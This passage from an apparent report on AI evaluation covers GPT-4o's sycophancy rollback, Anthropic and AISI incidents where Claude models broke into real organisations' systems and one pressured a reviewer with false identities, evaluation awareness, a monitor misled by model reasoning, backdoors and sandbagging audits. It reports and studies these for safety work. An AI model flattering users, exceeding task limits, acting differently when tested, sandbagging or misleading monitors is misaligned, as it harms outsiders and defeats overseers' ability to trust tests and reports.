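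Neither approach can show that a test was well designed. If Meta had attached a valid proof to the experimental Maverick's answers, voters would have known which weights produced them, but they might have liked the emoji-filled answers just as much. A proof of the weights also wouldn't cover filters or hidden instructions unless the company committed to those as well. And a company could prove the scores of 27 variants and publish only the best. To prevent that, the test's organiser would have to make companies register each variant's fingerprint before seeing its score, and the organiser would have to publish the list. Readers could then see how many variants the company had tried and allow for luck in the best score.

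## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: passing the tests and failing in use

Nearly three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. This time the company released the model it had tested, and most of the results were good, but the fourth assumption, that the tests cover the behaviour claimed, did not hold. Users soon found that ChatGPT was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

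### The checks before release

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback from users. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

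"Sycophancy" here covers more than flattery. OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful ideas.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main source of ratings, which had been limiting sycophancy.

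Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
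| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

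OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because the testers' unease was vague and they had no measurements to support it. But OpenAI had its experts try each model to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

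Outsiders had even less warning, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and made no effort to announce it. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, but it had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the launch in May 2024, so the original documents described a much earlier version.

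### What the tests left out

An evaluation suite's scores give no information about behaviour that its tests don't cover, so OpenAI could get good results from a model that flattered its users. Readers can easily mistake good results for evidence that a model is safe in general, especially when the tests have a broad name like "safety evaluations". OpenAI's safety tests dealt mostly with people who wanted to do harm, rather than with users whom ChatGPT encouraged to act on a foolish impulse.

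The problem with the A/B test was what OpenAI counted. Real users could ask whatever they liked, so the conversations were about as close to ordinary use as a test's can be, and more test questions would not have helped. But a thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer at that moment, and people may like being flattered. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, so the A/B test was likely to reward the same fault that the training had encouraged.

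### Tests added since

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

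OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first published sycophancy scores. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, the fast model gave 69% fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o to free users and 75% fewer to paying users.

These results are encouraging, with two reservations. First, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The drop in the live results was about as large as the 64% drop on the fixed messages, which is somewhat reassuring, but a grader with the same blind spots could have produced both. Second, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn. A score for the withdrawn version would have shown whether the new test could detect the fault that prompted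 it.

In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. A related post by OpenAI lists psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance as the three areas it worked on. By August 2026 the tests included long conversations with simulated users, in which a grader checks every answer instead of only the last. The card for that month's new default models in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports the share of answers that complied with its policies:

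| | Previous default model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI acknowledged that Sol's drop on self-harm was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, saying that experiments with real users had found no increase in bad answers, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI may be right, because it had deliberately built the simulations around hard cases. But an online experiment can easily miss a problem that affects few people. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week, according to OpenAI figures reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. A week-long experiment on 100,000 users would include only about 150 such people.

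The August card has no section on sycophancy itself, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18.

### When a test measures something else

OpenAI had treated users' approval as a sign that the April 2025 update was better, but the update wasn't an improvement. The A/B test lacked construct validity because it didn't measure what OpenAI took it to measure.

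In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and cut them to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model narrowed those to 522, which 29 experts read. The experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

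| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Makers gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Makers used error margins or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmark used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Makers took questions only from whatever material was easily available | 12.3% |
| Makers did so for part of the benchmark | 27.0% |

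Other researchers would dispute 47.8% of the definitions that the makers did give, and the review mentions "harmlessness" as a typical case. Two benchmarks of harmlessness can therefore give different results for the same model without either containing a mistake.

Easily available questions have a different limitation. Some benchmarks reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

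Bean and colleagues also applied their advice to GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included some of the originals.

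The figures have limits. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, not the private tests that companies run before a launch. Outsiders usually can't tell whether those tests are better or worse.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic ways to check validity with data. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability are related. Discriminant validity means that those scores are less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. For sycophancy, one test might count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and another how often it praises a hopeless business plan. If models that did well on one test did no better than average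 on the other, a company could fix the first problem and report a better "sycophancy" score while its model still praised hopeless plans.

### How much a clean result rules out

A sycophancy test in April 2025 could have been small. If the updated model had endorsed a bad idea in one of every 20 relevant conversations, a test of 100 such conversations would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one example. Detecting rarer failures reliably would take a much larger test.

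Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run at the usual 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
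|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. But a model that failed on average once in 10,000 uses, which is 100 times a day at this volume, would have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of actual use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Companies seldom have a random sample, and even a good sample goes out of date when new kinds of people start using the product, much as Epic's accuracy figure did not hold at other hospitals. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly. These harder tests tend to overestimate how often the model fails in use, but only for the kinds of failure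 they include. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The upper bound also depends on whether the tests are independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 requests reworded 100 times each, and all versions of a request pass or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent tests.

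### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can learn more from a test the model passed by looking at how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour. A model that refuses a request 1,000 times may still have a small chance of complying the next time. A developer can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it, or estimate it by asking the same question many times.

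Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it. In a made-up example, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who tried 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

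They tried this on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 automatically written queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

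The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, but attackers change tactics when one fails. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries a day. The method also needs either the model's word probabilities or extensive repeated sampling, so it is much more useful to a developer than to someone reading a system card.

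A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reduces the repeated sampling needed for a single query. The tester steers a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then corrects the count for how much more likely the steering made them. This measures the risk of queries the tester already has, but doesn't reveal which queries other people will send.

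### Right once and right every time

Rare failures also matter when a user needs a model to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

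The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions. The average for the same five models fell to 86%.

| | Single try | All 16 tries in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

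The last column is each single-try score raised to the 16th power. The real results are much better because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. But it may still do well on variants of that question. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any error had errors in only one of their four questions. A test that asks each question in a single form could easily miss the form the model gets wrong.

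The researchers kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had got wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail at simple tasks in general. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured whether people could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

Kelly and colleagues also found that, across 19 types of task, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for the models. Logical deduction was hard for people and almost always easy for the models, but the models often miscounted objects or misread text in pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Someone who writes tests by imagining what would be difficult is therefore likely to miss some of the ways models fail.

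### Flaws that testing cannot find

In theory, testing can fail completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add a secret trigger to any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. In the paper's example, a firm that a bank hires to train a loan approval model could sell applicants a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the key holder can produce, so the bank could test the model for years without hitting one by chance. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that such signatures are infeasible to forge.

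So no feasible amount of black-box testing can clear a model if the buyer doesn't trust its trainer. The theorem assumes that the trainer plants a trigger on purpose, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary models contain one. Accidental faults are usually much easier to find, and users ran into GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. Deliberate faults can be easier to find too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker installs a trigger only through the labels on poisoned training data, a defender with the model's weights and enough examples of the trigger can work out the rule behind it.

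### What suites do well

If a model praises a plainly dangerous plan in a single test conversation, that proves the model has this fault, whether or not the tests are a fair sample of use. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder, because a run with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and only under the assumptions above. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore disprove a company's claim that its model never does something, but can't confirm it.

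Suites are also easy to rerun. Once someone has written the questions and a way to grade the answers, a company can test every new version in the same way, which testers who go by feel can't be expected to do. This makes suites good for finding what has got worse, as long as the versions being compared are tested together. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. It reruns older models so that it can print their scores next to the new ones.

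The self-harm test of August 2026, for example, showed a drop of 6.6 points before the launch, and OpenAI published the figure along with its reasons for going ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such figure for sycophancy, only a few testers' sense that something was off.

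## Claude's system cards and the cyber-testing incidents of 2026

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic had more warning of its own problem. In the summer of 2026, it found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability, and its system cards had already described both traits it later blamed. But a reader of the cards could not have worked out how often those traits would appear in such a test or how much harm they might do.

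### What happened

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran them without the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, came on 30 July 2026. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had not told them where they could look for the data. The machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

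In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name and gained access to its users' data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran, and then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before the disclosure and neither had noticed anything.

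The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5.

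In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who reviewed its changes. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but an agent also exceeded those limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

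The public can't use the models in these configurations. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the models than about the products built on them. They also prompted inquiries by the European Commission.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

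In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about where they were, arguably with good reason. Anthropic withdrew that account on 9 September, after running experiments that replayed parts of the transcripts with changes.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen during its incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It gave up its original plan only when they inserted a line stating that the system was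 live.

The most encouraging observation in the July post, that Anthropic's newest, unreleased model stopped by itself, was also weaker than it looked. When the researchers restarted that run many times from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the restarts.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two traits. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

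### What the cards had conveyed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had described both traits "in previous system cards". The June card for Mythos 5 confirms this, reporting that the model sometimes engaged in "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals" and that its internal activity indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also cites two milder cases from its cards. Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical, and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searched for users' credentials.

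The phrase "reckless or destructive" is blunt, and a careful reader would have expected Mythos 5 to do some damage if given the chance. But fixing prices in a simulation is much less severe than spending hours attacking outsiders. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic concedes that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had reported before, and that it had not seen this coming from its pre-release tests.

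The cards gave less information about how often the behaviour occurred. "Sometimes" could mean one run in a thousand or every other run. The summary in the June card instead ranked Mythos 5's behaviour as about as good as that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models and those of other developers.

Anthropic and AISI have since tested several models in simulations based on the incidents, and the results provide a check on that ranking. The AISI figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 invented scenarios.

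| Model | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In this situation, Mythos 5 was far worse than Opus 4.8. AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because that model often ran out of room before it finished, but Anthropic's results show the same pattern. The comparison with other developers doesn't hold here either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs.

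The card's ranking held in some situations. Anthropic later scored its models for motivated reasoning in 12 other simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 4.8 and the older models 4.5 or more, the same order as in the card. A model can keep its place in a general ranking and still be by far the worst in one kind of situation.

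A single percentage in the card would not have been enough either. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of Anthropic's runs, but tried to deliver harmful code in only 1% of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Readers need these details before drawing any conclusion about how the model will act elsewhere.

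### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Its tests did not cover the behaviour, so the fourth assumption failed, as it had for GPT-4o.

The tests were also too coarse to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. The training for one included exercises in which the model met a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A later copy of the model, trained on a wider range of these exercises, averaged about 2.8 for motivated reasoning, compared with 4.1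 for the released version.

Tests that ask a model what it would be right to do can miss such a fault entirely. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted AISI's worst run just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every trial. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked after seeing the kind of evidence that led them to predict real harm when asked.

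The card had already reported the same pattern in Fable 5, which called price-fixing wrong and then did it. Readers could have taken this as a warning not to rely on the model's stated views.

### Two searches of the records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later. By the next day, it had found the three incidents, comprising six runs, among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude might have had internet access.

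This search missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had its own doubts about the alignment tests of Opus 4.6. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

In that run, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so, and it tried to quit seven more times. Meanwhile, it got into an outsider's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others, partly because the model tried to stop.

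The timing matters more for anyone who relies on system cards. The incident happened before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and published its card, so the evidence was already in the company's files. Anthropic had run the test, but that doesn't mean somebody had read what happened during it. The company says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, by automated means and after the fact.

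It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, but it doesn't show that there were only four. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four known ones. The real chance may be higher, because the researchers designed the search after seeing those four.

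The searches also show that the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the larger search. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outsider and no reason to try, whereas AISI's runs combined a hard task with an open connection.

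A company could truthfully print either number in a system card. The second is more useful to someone who plans to give the model a hard task and an internet connection, but it is imprecise. Even if the 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and they weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

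### Measuring evaluation awareness

The fifth assumption is that a model behaves in use as it did under test. This is doubtful whenever the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways, with widely different results.

Evaluators can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions a test. They can also ask the model directly, either by interrupting a run or after it ends. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Neither number is definitive, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and asking about the purpose of an exercise may prompt the suspicion. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* compares 162 ways of asking. It also identifies details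 that give a test away, such as the word "testbed", a special tool for submitting answers or an oddly formal user.

Developers can also search a model's activations for signs of recognition.

System cards have reported evaluation awareness for some time. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview (April 2026) considered, without saying so, that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs of evaluation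 awareness than before.

These figures show that a reader can no longer assume a leading model mistakes its tests for real work. They don't show a trend, because the companies used different tests and measures.

A model's behaviour also depends on what kind of test it treats a prompt as. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied an open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety questions. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it treated the user as testing its ability than when it treated the user as testing its limits. Mythos 5 may have been an extreme case of this. It treated real systems as part of a hacking exercise, where attacking is the way to succeed, and behaved worse as a result.

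### Why a good result suffers more

Suppose a sound model takes a forbidden action in one case out of 1,000, and an unsound one does so in one out of five. A tester runs 50 tests without knowing which model they have.

| Result of 50 tests | If neither model recognises tests | If the unsound model recognises 90% and behaves well in those |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden actions | Favours "sound" by about 67,000 to 1 | Favours "sound" by 2.6 to 1 |
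| At least one forbidden action | Favours "unsound" by about 20 to 1 | Favours "unsound" by about 13 to 1 |

Evaluation awareness makes the clean result almost worthless as evidence, because the unsound model now has better than a one in three chance of passing all 50 tests. The bad result loses little of its value as evidence, because the model misbehaved even though it had a reason to behave well.

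A test may, however, overstate how badly a model would act in use if the model acts badly because it has correctly worked out that nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this simulation awareness and treat it separately. It complicates their results for GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs but stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results. No other model stated this in more than 24% of runs.

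Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take such misbehaviour seriously, and the July incidents support this advice. Mythos 5 also wrongly called its surroundings simulated. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell whether they are.

The same problem makes it hard to know whether Anthropic has fixed the fault. Its newer models did much better in AISI's simulations, and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code. Anthropic thinks better training is responsible. AISI points out that the newer models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test, and it can't separate the two explanations. The copy of Mythos 5 with extra training supports Anthropic's view, since that training clearly changed its scores. But Anthropic measured those scores in simulations too, and practice at stopping in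 artificial exercises might also teach a model to recognise them.

### When the model knows who is asking

A model might also behave differently for a user it recognises. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested this in August 2026. According to the newsletter article *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026), the lab tried 280 user identities on 24 models across four tasks.

In the main version of the experiment, the model worked as a coding assistant and had the user's email address and a short memory file with their name and professional background. Assistants often have such details in ordinary use. The researchers varied the user's identity and compared the model's behaviour, so they could measure the effect of identity without relying on the model to report that it had recognised anyone.

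When the user appeared to be a famous figure in AI, the models' behaviour shifted by a small but statistically significant amount. The shift often remained when a model did not mention recognising the person. In those cases, someone checking its reasoning for signs of recognition would have found none, and could have taken the result for the model's normal behaviour. A researcher can see the difference only by running the same task under several names. The results give auditors another reason to use names that a model won't associate with AI research.

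### What testers can do about it

The small effect Transluce found is the most direct reason to think that tests remain informative. If recognising a well-known AI researcher barely changes a model's behaviour, most results should carry over to other users. But a user's name is only one clue, and a model that recognises the whole situation as an alignment test may change its behaviour much more. An average can also hide a rare, large change. If misbehaviour rose by 50 percentage points in one task out of 50 and stayed the same in the rest, the average would rise by only one point.

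More realistic tests would help, and AISI is working on them, but the incidents have made this harder. Access to the real internet made AISI's exercise realistic, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models without the usual filters to keep their exercises off the internet by default and to specify which systems are off limits. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the ambiguity in which Mythos 5 went wrong, and a model may more easily recognise a sealed exercise as a test. AISI hopes to keep some of the realism by controlling connections more finely.

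Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for information missing from its written output. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences. It examined 234 actions where the model had explicitly called its environment simulated, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. This suggests that the model may have had doubts it didn't express. But the tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive by itself.

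Developers can also sample what models do in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did not reveal its most concerning behaviour, which emerged only after Anthropic had started using the model internally, under monitoring. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all of its staff's use of AI agents. Evidence from real use is the closest to what readers of a system card want to know, but much of it arrives after the card is published, and only the developer holds the records.

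Monitoring also works poorly if the model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

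## Experiments with planted behaviours: what testing alone finds

Nobody knows how many incidents Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts missed, because there is no complete list to check it against. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and another team, which knows nothing about the training, tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the trait is, the researchers can measure what auditors find with each kind of access.

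### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a model to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

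The successful teams used several methods. One was sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can try to label. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Searching the training data was more direct for teams that had it, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly through documents about the reward models' mistakes.

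The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but there were only four teams. If exactly one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, the chance that it would be the team with the least access was still one in four. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the score alone doesn't show how much each helped. Real faults, unlike the planted one, are also rarely described in the training data.

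### Models that hide what they can do

In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) described a harder game, run mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities during a test. Companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbagged could go on sale with too few.

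One research team prepared ten models, five for a practice game and five for the real one. In the real game, two models were sandbagging, which means they did worse than they could on some tests, unless the input contained a secret cue. The cue let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A single audit team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The table gives the auditors' confidence that each model was sandbagging.

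| Model | What it was | Before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model out of five before they could train the models, and two out of five afterwards. They had declared Cedar the only model fit to release. They probably overstated their confidence, because a sandbagger counted as caught only if they reported at least 90% confidence. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first score is only weak evidence that the auditors did worse than guessing.

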